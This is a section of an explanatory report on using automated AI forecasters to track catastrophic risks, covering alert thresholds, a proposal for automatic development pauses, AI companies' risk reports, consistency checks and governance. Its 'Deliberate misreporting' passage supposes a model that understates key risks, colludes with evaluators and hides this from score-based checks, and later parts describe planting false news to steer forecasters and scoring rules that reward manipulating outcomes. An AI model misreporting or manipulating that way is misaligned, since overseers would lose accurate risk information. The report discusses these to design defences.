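When software forecasts every day, a false-alarm rate of 5% a month also allows a false alert on each question on only about one day in 600. In the earlier example of random variation between runs, a six-point change occurred by chance on one day in 20. To reach 5% a month under the same assumptions, the organization would have to ignore changes smaller than about ten points. But many serious risks start at 1% or 2%, and a rise from there to 8% would not trigger an alert. Thresholds for unlikely events should probably use ratios, such as a tripling of the probability, together with a rerun to rule out random variation.

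The organization can raise the threshold or add a second check. The table compares the results for a month, using assumed rates.

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.80 | 4.95 | 14% |
| Stricter threshold (50% detection, 1% false alarms) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 34% |
| Second system confirms 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones | 0.72 | 0.99 | 42% |
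| Second system confirms 90% of true alerts and 60% of false ones | 0.72 | 2.97 | 20% |

The second check is better than the stricter threshold if the two systems make different mistakes. The last row shows what happens if they often make the same ones, for example because both read the same misleading article. Before paying for a second system, the organization should measure how often that system would have confirmed the first system's past false alerts.

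### Matching the response to the threshold

Whether one true alert in seven is good enough depends on what an alert triggers. At $60 an hour, a four-hour investigation costs $240, so the organization pays about $1,700 for every true alert. Early warning of a serious break-in is probably worth far more than that. But if every alert delayed a product at a cost of $1 million, each true alert would cost about $7 million. An organization can therefore set a low threshold for investigating and a much higher one for stopping work.

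*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for advanced AI. A risk tier is a category of expected harm, and the company chooses its responses to each tier in advance. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The advantage is that managers have to decide how much risk to accept before a profitable product is waiting for approval.

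Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical estimates where the evidence supports them, and they think cybersecurity may be suitable because companies already report many incidents. For other risks, such as loss of control of an AI system, they consider the uncertainty too large and suggest written scenarios instead. Language models have overestimated rare events in simulated worlds, which supports this caution. An automated forecaster with the same fault could place an acceptable risk in the unacceptable tier.

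Experts seem more comfortable with thresholds that lead to scrutiny than with purely numerical rules. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that a company should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold scored 1.49, one of the highest ratings among 98 statements. The statement that thresholds should be at least partly numerical scored only 0.62, and about a third of respondents were neutral.

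The same experts strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people. They were very worried about conflicts of interest (1.54). An internal risk team faces a similar conflict if the manager who chooses the alert threshold also runs the project an alert would delay.

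### Abaluck's plan for automatic pauses

Abaluck's June 2026 proposal would take the threshold out of the companies' hands and connect it to the strongest possible response, a pause in development. It works as follows:

1. A government agency, or an outside body under contract to it, builds several automated forecasters from different frontier models. Abaluck calls them evaluators.
2. The evaluators receive read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every AI company above a set level of computing power or capability.
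3. Each evaluator independently forecasts dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, on the assumption that the company's current and planned work continues.
4. A dashboard tracks the probabilities, and a rule written beforehand combines them into one headline number, perhaps by taking the highest.
5. If that number crosses a threshold, the company pauses further frontier development while human auditors investigate.
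6. The company resumes work once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

The main attraction is better and earlier information. Many companies' safety commitments depend on tests of what a model can already do, and Abaluck argues that such tests may detect a dangerous change only after it has happened. An evaluator that reads research notes could predict the change. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof illustrates how much insiders can know that public forecasters don't.

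The four horizons help show when the risk is concentrated. Suppose the 12-month risk is 2%. If the one-month risk is 0.1%, most of the danger lies later and there is time to strengthen safeguards. If the one-month risk is 1%, half the danger falls in the next month, and a slow audit would be of little use.

Until the evaluators pass Abaluck's validation tests, superforecasters would supplement them with less frequent forecasts. Companies could get a second source of inside information by running internal prediction markets in which employees must trade with money the company gives them.

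An evaluator built on one company's model would read the code of that company's competitors. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure environments with no outgoing network connection, and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This would protect trade secrets, but a company that has to pause may not learn what raised the evaluators' risk estimates, and so may not know what to fix. The public would get probabilities without reasons, which readers of the closed US prediction market found hard to use. The regulator would have to send news into the secure environments, since forecasters do much worse without it. A single system with access to every leading company's code would also be an attractive target for spies.

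**The threshold.** Abaluck leaves this undecided, beyond saying that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. A simple cost-benefit rule shows why the choice is difficult. A pause is worthwhile if

probability of the event × harm × share of the risk that the pause removes > cost of the pause

Suppose the event would kill a million people, the regulator values each life at $10 million, and a pause would remove half the risk. The expected benefit of a pause is the event's probability times $5 trillion. A pause that costs $5 billion is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.1%, and one that costs $50 billion is worthwhile if it is above 1%. On these assumptions, a regulator would need to know whether the true risk is nearer 0.1% or 0.3%, but nobody can check forecasts that precisely, because telling those two apart takes about 12,000 resolved questions.

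The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a pause would help. Abaluck acknowledges that this causal question matters more to the decision than the evaluators' forecasts. But the answer depends on the details of the regulation, so the forecasts would show that some action is needed but not which one.

Another problem is that using the highest of several forecasts as the headline would tend to overstate the risk. If ten risks each have a true chance of 1%, and forecasts typically miss by half a point in either direction, the highest of the ten forecasts will average nearly 1.8%. The headline would also tend to rise whenever the regulator added another risk to the dashboard. The rule for ending a pause could leave it in place indefinitely, because a pause doesn't make a model safer by itself. If the auditors find nothing to fix, the forecast may never fall.

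A company that expects a pause might make its research safer, which is what Abaluck wants, or it might hide evidence. Employees could discuss alarming results in person and leave them out of their notes. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check that records are complete, with penalties for concealment ranging from fines to criminal charges. Evaluators should also allow for missing information in their forecasts. If gaps in the records raise the forecast risk, an honest company has a reason to keep complete records. Models might also hide code from evaluators, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this.

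These problems are much smaller if the forecasts trigger an inspection instead of a pause. A false alarm would then take up a few weeks of auditors' time, the company would have less to gain from hiding evidence, and the regulator could set the threshold low. An inspection trigger also fits the survey by Schuett and colleagues better. Its weakness is that a company could continue dangerous work during the inspection. Abaluck suggests that companies could pilot the programme themselves, and an inspection trigger would be easier for them to try than a pause.

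### What Anthropic's risk reports contain

Anthropic already publishes regular assessments of catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and set out plans for monitoring and reducing it. The policy's main text does not require a numerical probability for any dated event.

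At least one of the policy's thresholds does depend on a forecast. Anthropic can cross the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research if it observes "or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of progress, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic therefore has to predict the pace of progress, but the policy doesn't require the prediction in a form that can be scored. Each report must review changes in safeguards and in the company's plans since the last one, but it doesn't have to check whether earlier risk ratings were accurate.

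The ratings are verbal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the second report came out on 14 August and runs to 186 pages. A blog post on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell whether the probability went up by half or by a factor of ten, and both ratings will look correct if no disaster follows.

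The same post describes an eleven-month gap in a safety filter that Anthropic had previously missed. The discovery led the company to revise its view of past chemical and biological risk. An automated forecaster that relied on the company's own description of its safeguards could have repeated the mistake every day for eleven months, so organizations that use daily forecasts still need to check that their safeguards work.

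Outside reviewers provide some of the scrutiny that scores would give. METR, which evaluates AI risks, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". The actual risk could still have been very low. A series of scored forecasts would instead show whether the people who wrote the report's argument tend to be right.

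The policy's history also bears on whether a company would keep a pause rule it had set for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot follow those recommendations unilaterally, because a company that paused alone could leave less careful competitors in the lead. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong argument that the risk is contained.

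Anthropic's reason for the change supports a trigger that applies to every company at once, as Abaluck's would. But a national regulator could not impose such a trigger on foreign competitors, so the same objection might apply between countries.

Anthropic could add scored forecasts without changing this structure. Each Risk Report might include ten questions that resolve before the next report, such as whether a test of the safety filters will find a serious flaw or whether an unreleased model will cross a capability threshold. Ten questions every three to six months would produce 20 to 40 results a year, which is too few to prove much about accuracy but enough to detect severe overconfidence.

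### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers of frontier models to make and carry out plans for managing risks from the models they use internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Developers must also report their safeguards and any remaining risk. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

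A description of remaining risk concerns harm that hasn't happened, but according to this account, the three frameworks don't require a probability, a deadline or a later check against the outcome. A company could apparently comply by writing that the remaining risk is low. It could also volunteer numerical forecasts, though its lawyers might object to a document that put a 5% chance on an incident that later occurred.

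Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a report published every three to six months could easily have missed that period. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring an extra analysis within 30 days after the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Weekly forecasts would have produced six updates in those six weeks, and a rising probability could have prompted the company to write a report.

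They also suggest giving regulators some information in confidence, such as signs of insider threats. Companies could use the same channel to share forecasts that would help an attacker if they were public, such as a forecast that the chance of a successful break-in had tripled this week.

### What governments do with forecasts

The best-documented government programmes still rely on human forecasters. INFER, the American platform that shared questions with Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, became part of the research organization RAND in 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, or about 263 per question. One US government client asked for forecasts on economic crises, military action in the South China Sea and conflict in Syria, and used them in a wider effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely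 but serious events.

RAND also hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with its analysts. This addresses one of the failures of the closed US prediction market, whose forecasts hardly ever appeared in finished intelligence reports. An analyst who works with a forecaster every week is more likely to use the forecasts. In another project, researchers compared the crowd's forecasts about Chinese chip-making equipment with those of RAND's analysts to help draft policy proposals. The overview identifies no government decision that changed because of a forecast, although the programme in its new form was only a few months old.

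An automated forecaster could fit into this arrangement fairly easily. It could update all 124 questions daily, which would cost about $45,000 a year at $1 per forecast, and the six forecasters could explain the important changes to analysts. Classified questions would be harder, because the agency would need a model that runs on its own secure network and a way to bring public news onto it.

No AI company or government appears to have published a record of routinely running an automated forecaster on its own risk questions, with dates, probabilities and eventual scores. Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a record, and RAND's overview describes human forecasters. The lack of published records is little evidence about what happens in private. An intelligence agency would have good reasons to keep its questions secret, and an AI company might not want to publish its estimate of how likely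 its models are to be stolen. Both could still release the number of questions, the share that resolved Yes, the average score and the score a simple base rate would have earned. Those four figures would reveal no secrets and let outsiders judge whether the forecasts were any good.

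## What oversight the forecasters themselves need

Outsiders can judge a forecaster by its published average score, but only after many questions have resolved. By then an organization may have relied for months on a system that had changed, read false news or understated a serious risk. The organization needs checks that work sooner, but each available check misses some problems.

### Changed models and lost sources

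An automated forecaster can change without anyone in the organization deciding to change it, because suppliers update or withdraw the models and news services it uses. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) could not test a leading system published earlier that year because the Google news service the system relied on was no longer available.

Before a planned switch, the organization can run the old and new systems on the same day on all 100 of its open questions. At $1 per forecast, this costs $200. Resolved questions would be a poorer test because their answers can leak to the systems.

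The comparison needs a baseline, since forecasts vary even when nothing has changed. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, reran forecasters on questions about stock returns and counted how often the resulting decision (up, down or no call) changed. It changed in 18% of cases for a system that forecast once and in 9% for one that took the median of eight forecasts. If nine decisions in 100 change when the median system gets a new model, that may be chance, but 25 changes would almost certainly mean the new model is behaving differently.

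On a risk list, few forecasts will cross a decision threshold, so the organization should also compare the average log-odds. If the log-odds of one question typically move by 0.3 between reruns, the average over 100 independent questions moves by only about 0.03. A new model that raised every 2% forecast to 2.5% would shift the average by 0.23, far more than usual, but the change on any single question would look like normal variation.

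This test shows that two systems differ, but not which is better, and it can miss a new weakness. Zhang and Stadie tested how two well-known forecasting designs responded to a false news article. With three fast, cheap models inside, the designs reversed 54% and 60% of the forecasts that had pointed away from what the article suggested. With Grok 4.20 inside, they reversed 96% and 93%. A comparison on ordinary news might not have revealed this difference, so resistance to false news needs its own test at every switch.

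A small panel of human forecasters provides a benchmark that no supplier can update. The panel has to keep forecasting, or the benchmark will go out of date, as ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline has.

The 100-question organization could ask three people to forecast 20 randomly chosen questions each month without seeing the machine's forecasts. At ten minutes per forecast, this would take them a total of 120 hours a year. About 64 of the questions would resolve during the year. If the gap between people and machine varied from question to question as much as it did in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, a year's results would measure the average gap to within about four and a half points. The organization could then notice a serious decline in the machine's performance, but not a slight one.

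Disagreement between the panel and the machine is visible much earlier. If their forecasts are usually within a few points of each other and suddenly diverge, someone can investigate that week. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in the process, which makes experts and decision-makers think about possible futures together. A panel would preserve a little of that shared thinking.

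### When probabilities contradict each other

Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of logic and probability, so they can be run before any outcome is known. Suppose that on 1 April the system gives a 30% chance that the company will have a critical safety incident by 30 June. In a separate run, it gives a 90% chance that the company will reach 30 June without one. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%. A trader who sold bets paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever happened.

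The forecasts of a 30% chance of an incident and a 90% chance of no incident must contain at least 20 points of error between them, but the contradiction doesn't show where the error is. If the 30% is right, the other forecast should have been 70%. If the 90% is right, the risk of an incident is only 10%. With an alert threshold of 15%, the company would act on a 30% risk but not on a 10% risk.

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecaster under a standard market formula. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, then

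violation = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The example scores 0.067. The researchers count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what a forecaster gets for giving an event 50% and its negation 60%. The measure is stricter near zero and one. If the forecaster gives an event 1% and its negation 96%, the sum is only three points short of 100%, but the score is also about 0.01. This strictness suits a risk list, where the difference between 1% and 4% can matter a great deal.

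Paleka and colleagues used ten checks to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. One compares its answers to the same question in different words. Another tests whether it gives an event a higher probability than something that event implies, which it shouldn't. A third tests whether the chance of a delay, multiplied by the chance of an incident given a delay, equals the chance of both. The negation check tests whether the chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed that check on more than half of the question pairs.

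Some checks are much better guides to accuracy than others. Across the forecasters in the study, violations of the conditional check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Violations of the negation check correlated at 0.60 and −0.36. The study compared only a few forecasters, and the correlation is partly due to stronger models, which tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

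Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1, so the example above is ordinary.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to remove the contradictions. For each question they generated related ones, such as its negation and stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and a smaller model trained for this task revised each probability using the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. The table compares this method with simpler ones on 1,587 test questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

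| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in failures to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |

The untrained language model removed every contradiction and became less accurate. This is possible because the rules restrict only how probabilities relate to each other. Forecasts of 10% and 90% for an incident and its absence are consistent, but so are 30% and 70%, or 99% and 1%. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional check, since 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Forecasts can also be consistent when they are based on a false report of a break-in.

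Paleka and colleagues had similar trouble when they forced an older model to be consistent. The model did better on the checks they had corrected for, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. Splitting the difference in the safety example gives 20%, which is an improvement if the true risk is 20% but spoils a correct forecast if it is 30%. The reasoning is useful for deciding which number to trust. Without it, the gain from Yuan and colleagues' method fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

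Running a negation check on all 100 questions every week costs an organization about $570 a year with the cheapest bot. The largest contradictions should go to a person who reads both explanations, because correcting them automatically would hide a useful sign that the system has misinterpreted something.

### False and one-sided news

A forecaster that searches the news depends on whatever anyone has published. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions, using private archives of real news with invented reports added. After reading a false article, the models reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had contradicted it. False articles changed more than half of decisions, compared with about a fifth for genuine articles in the same position.

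Systems that searched more thoroughly were more likely to find the false article. The researchers used published descriptions to rebuild two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI. These found the article in about nine runs out of ten, compared with one in six for a system that searched once. On political questions, when they did their own searches, they reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that had opposed the article. Each archive held only a few thousand passages, so a search of the whole web would probably find any one false article less often.

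The damage from false news did not show up in average accuracy. On the stock questions, the forecasters were right 48% of the time with clean news and 52% with false news. But their accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) did find that false articles had a large effect on scores. In its tests of small open models on 500 resolved questions, five false articles per question worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. These articles always argued against the forecaster's original answer, whereas Zhang and Stadie's supported the correct answer about half the time. When all the false articles supported No, the same forecaster's score improved slightly, because 85% of the questions resolved No.

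That result is worrying for risk lists, where most questions also resolve No. Someone could plant reassuring news to hide a real threat while improving the programme's average score.

Rules about where information comes from offer some protection if software enforces them. Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or common outlets, and the forecasts moved by about 21 points in every case, so the publisher's name apparently made no difference to the model. A program that admitted only the 2,000 most common publishers stopped articles from unknown sites without reducing accuracy, but it failed when a false article carried an approved publisher's name. The program therefore has to verify who published each article, for example by accepting only feeds that the publisher has digitally signed, although a real publisher can still repeat a false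 story.

Asking a model to spot false articles works badly. Zhang and Stadie found that models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't check recent events. The strongest defence in the study combined such a filter with separate forecasts from different parts of the archive. It stopped small attacks but not larger ones, and it discarded 39% of the genuine news. With no attack, it changed 29% of decisions, while a simple rerun changed 9%. It also requires an organization to control its own news archive, so a system that searches the open web can't use it.

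A more practical rule may be that when a single report pushes a forecast past an alert threshold, a person looks for an independent source before the company takes any expensive step. In the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, the supervising model noted thin sourcing in 29% of runs with false news, but it rarely changed the final number. The program could send those cases to a person at almost no extra cost. But the first report of a real break-in may also come from one source, and neither study measured how many genuine warnings this rule would delay. A phone call to the supplier would keep the delay to hours.

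Honest sources can also mislead a forecaster if they share a slant. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied 111 prediction markets about Ukraine. On questions about territory, English-language texts moved models toward predicting Russian captures, and 64% to 72% of those moves were wrong when judged against market prices. A model that already knew the outcomes made the same error about as often, so the researchers attribute the error mainly to the texts.

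The news collection came from 2,217 websites, but 89% of it was Western media and none of it was Ukrainian-language analysis, so counting outlets would have greatly overstated their independence. The average bias was small, though it rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points above the market price. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias but had mixed effects on accuracy and made forecasts about diplomacy worse. A government could forecast its most important questions separately with each group of sources and report the range.

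### A company's model and the company's risks

An AI company's own model is the obvious choice of forecaster because it costs little and lets the company keep confidential records in-house. But the company trained the model, writes its questions and chooses the records it reads, and a high risk forecast could delay a profitable product. The model's forecasts may therefore be too low even if nobody intends to mislead.

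The company can easily test for part of this problem by asking about the same facts twice, once under its own name and once under a competitor's. If the model estimates a 3% risk for its maker and 5% for the competitor, it favours its maker. The test can't reveal whether the records were selected to flatter the company, because both versions use the same records.

The stronger remedy is to use evaluators from different developers, as Abaluck proposes. He would also keep AI companies from knowing which models are in use, making it harder for a company to tailor its records to a particular evaluator. A competitor's model may have the opposite bias, so whoever runs the evaluators could use the median of several models as the official forecast and publish the company's own number beside it. However, models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

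A forecast can also serve the interests of the company that publishes it. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is not reassured by the world's most powerful companies controlling the forecasting systems. If a company announces a 1% chance of a serious incident, a regulator may decide an inspection isn't worth the trouble. The regulator should ask who wrote the question and who will decide the answer before giving the forecast any weight.

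### Deliberate misreporting

A more speculative concern is that a capable model with goals of its own might deliberately understate a risk if a high forecast would lead people to restrict it or a similar model. Abaluck describes collusion between evaluators and the models they assess as a risk that could arise as models become more sophisticated, but does not claim that anyone has observed it in a forecasting programme.

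A good track record would be weak evidence against this. Suppose a model forecasts honestly on 317 of the year's 320 questions but reports 1% instead of 5% on the three that matter most. The expected Brier score on each of those three worsens by 0.04², or 0.0016. This raises the yearly average by 0.000015, which is too little for any organization to detect.

Comparing forecasts from independent models makes people more likely to notice when one model understates a risk. If one forecasts 1% and two others forecast 5%, someone has a reason to investigate the difference. The comparison won't reveal the error if all the models understate the risk, so a human panel should also forecast the most serious questions, using the same confidential records as the models.

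Auditors can't rely on a model's written explanation of its forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed news articles from the prompts of a small forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large influence, removing it changed the forecast but not the stated reasoning. This doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive, since an explanation can be incomplete for other reasons. When the researchers inserted misleading evidence, the explanation hid that evidence's influence only 2.9% of the time.

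Measurements of the model's internal activity were more informative than its written reasoning. The size of the change in the forecast had a correlation of 0.57 with the change in these measurements, but only 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning. The measurements also predicted whether the forecast would go up or down in 84% of cases. Some of the researchers work for Goodfire, which develops such methods. The main tests used a model with eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest systems.

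These measurements require access to the model itself, which customers who buy forecasts over the internet don't have. An organization could insist on this access for its most serious questions or use a model with public weights. Anyone can do the simpler test of removing a source and running the forecast again. Abaluck treats varied evaluators as one of several precautions, alongside adversarial testing and monitoring of models' reasoning.

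### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast is performative if it influences the event it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. Risk forecasts are meant to influence the events they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it.

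Suppose a supplier's security problems create a 30% chance of a break-in at an AI company, and suspending the supplier's access cuts that chance to 3%. The company suspends access whenever the forecast is above 10%. If the forecast is 30%, the company suspends access and the break-in almost certainly doesn't happen, so a warning that reduced the risk looks like a false alarm in the records.

| Forecast | Response | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
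|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 30% | 0.283 |
| 10% | None | 30% | 0.250 |
| 11% | Access suspended | 3% | 0.036 |
| 30% | Access suspended | 3% | 0.102 |

No forecast is correct, whether in the table or not, because a forecast above 10% makes the chance 3% and any other forecast makes it 30%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma and illustrates it with a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing. According to *Performative Prediction*, a correct forecast exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. An alert threshold makes the outcome jump suddenly, so a company that uses one can easily face the dilemma. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions are always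 achievable under a different test of accuracy, but that they are often undesirable.

A forecast of 11% gets the best score in the table, even though it is nobody's honest estimate of the danger. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the actual chance of the event. The forecast normally affects only the first term, but here it also changes p, so the forecaster can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

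This problem extends beyond the Brier score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast can exist but score worse than another forecast. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make themselves accurate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the AI scores as well by making a run likely as by making one unlikely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes a simple class of rules that doesn't.

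When a forecast prompts a company to act, the company can avoid most of the difficulty of scoring it by asking two conditional questions. For example, a forecaster might give a 3% chance of a break-in if the company suspends access and 30% if it doesn't. Both numbers can be correct. After suspending access, the company scores only the 3% forecast and marks the other as untested. If no break-in follows, the Brier score is 0.0009, and the 30% warning doesn't count as an error. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the suspension. If employees also become more careful after hearing the number, the forecast still influences the result.

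The untested forecast remains a problem. If the company always suspends access after a warning, the forecaster could say 90% instead of 30% and never lose a point. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can therefore fail even with conditional forecasts, and they offer two remedies. One ties part of the forecaster's reward to how well the company's decision turns out, so that there is nothing to gain from steering the company toward a bad choice. The other scores only the gap between the forecast and the actual chance. If one forecast q covers two similar suppliers with independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, one estimate of that gap is

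(q − y₁) × (q − y₂)

which averages (q − p)² over many pairs. The part of the score that rewards predictable outcomes has gone.

A company could also choose at random not to respond to one in ten of its least serious alerts, and count each of those results ten times to represent the alerts it acted on. The 100-question organization, with about 69 alerts a year, would get at most seven such tests a year, so evidence would build up slowly. A company should always respond to serious alerts, such as a possible theft of its model weights. For those, it can ask the forecaster a question that the response doesn't affect, such as whether investigators will find signs that an intruder had already tried to get in.

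Companies should be especially careful when they retrain a forecaster on their own records. If a company responds successfully to 20 warnings, its data will show 20 alarming reports followed by no harm. A model trained on that data without a record of the responses could learn that such reports don't signal danger.

### Who answers for a forecast

An organization that runs its own forecaster has to write its own rules about who is responsible for it, preferably before anyone disputes a forecast.

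Each question needs an owner who can act on the forecast. For a question about the theft of model weights, the owner would be the head of security, who is responsible for the wording and for the response to an alert. A different person should own the forecasting system, including its tests and updates. Neither should run the project that a high forecast would delay, and someone with no stake in the answer should resolve disputed questions.

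The log should let an outsider reconstruct any forecast. It should record the time, the exact question, the model version, the articles and internal records the system read, every run, the final probability, and what people did about it. It should also include a rating of the evidence. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the US intelligence standard requires analysts to state their confidence in the evidence as well as a probability. A 5% forecast based on three independent reports deserves more trust than one based on a single anonymous post.

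At about a gigabyte a day, a year of logs fits on one ordinary drive. The people who run the system shouldn't be able to edit the log. They also need to save a copy of each source as well as the link, so that an auditor can remove an article and rerun the forecast.

Managers must be free to disagree with an automated forecast, but they shouldn't be able to overwrite it. The manager who owns a question can record a different probability with a reason, act on it, and have it scored later. These overrides may reveal a problem long before the scores do. If a manager records a lower probability than the forecast in 18 of 20 cases, chance is a poor explanation, since 20 flips of a fair coin would give at least 18 heads only about once in 5,000 tries. The manager could still be right, because language models may overestimate rare events, so reviewers should examine the overrides without assuming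 the manager is at fault.

The organization should also decide in advance when to stop relying on the system. Reasonable rules might look like this:

| Problem | Immediate step | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Stop automatic alerts | The new model passes the comparison on open questions |
| Someone finds a false article among the sources | Withdraw every forecast that used it | Reruns without the article are complete |
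| Contradictions double within a month | Send all alerts to a person first | Staff have found and fixed the cause |
| The system does worse than the base rate over a year | Remove it from decisions | It beats the base rate on new questions |

In most of these cases the software can keep forecasting in the background, so staff have the data to decide whether to use it again. If it might be leaking confidential records, staff should disconnect it completely.

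Anyone on duty should be able to suspend automatic responses, because a delay could cause harm. Restarting the system should require approval from both its owner and an independent reviewer. A manager might want to switch off a forecaster whose numbers are inconvenient, so the board should receive a report of every shutdown with the last forecasts attached. While the system is off, the three panel members could update the ten most serious questions every week, in about five hours of work in total, and use base rates for the other 90.
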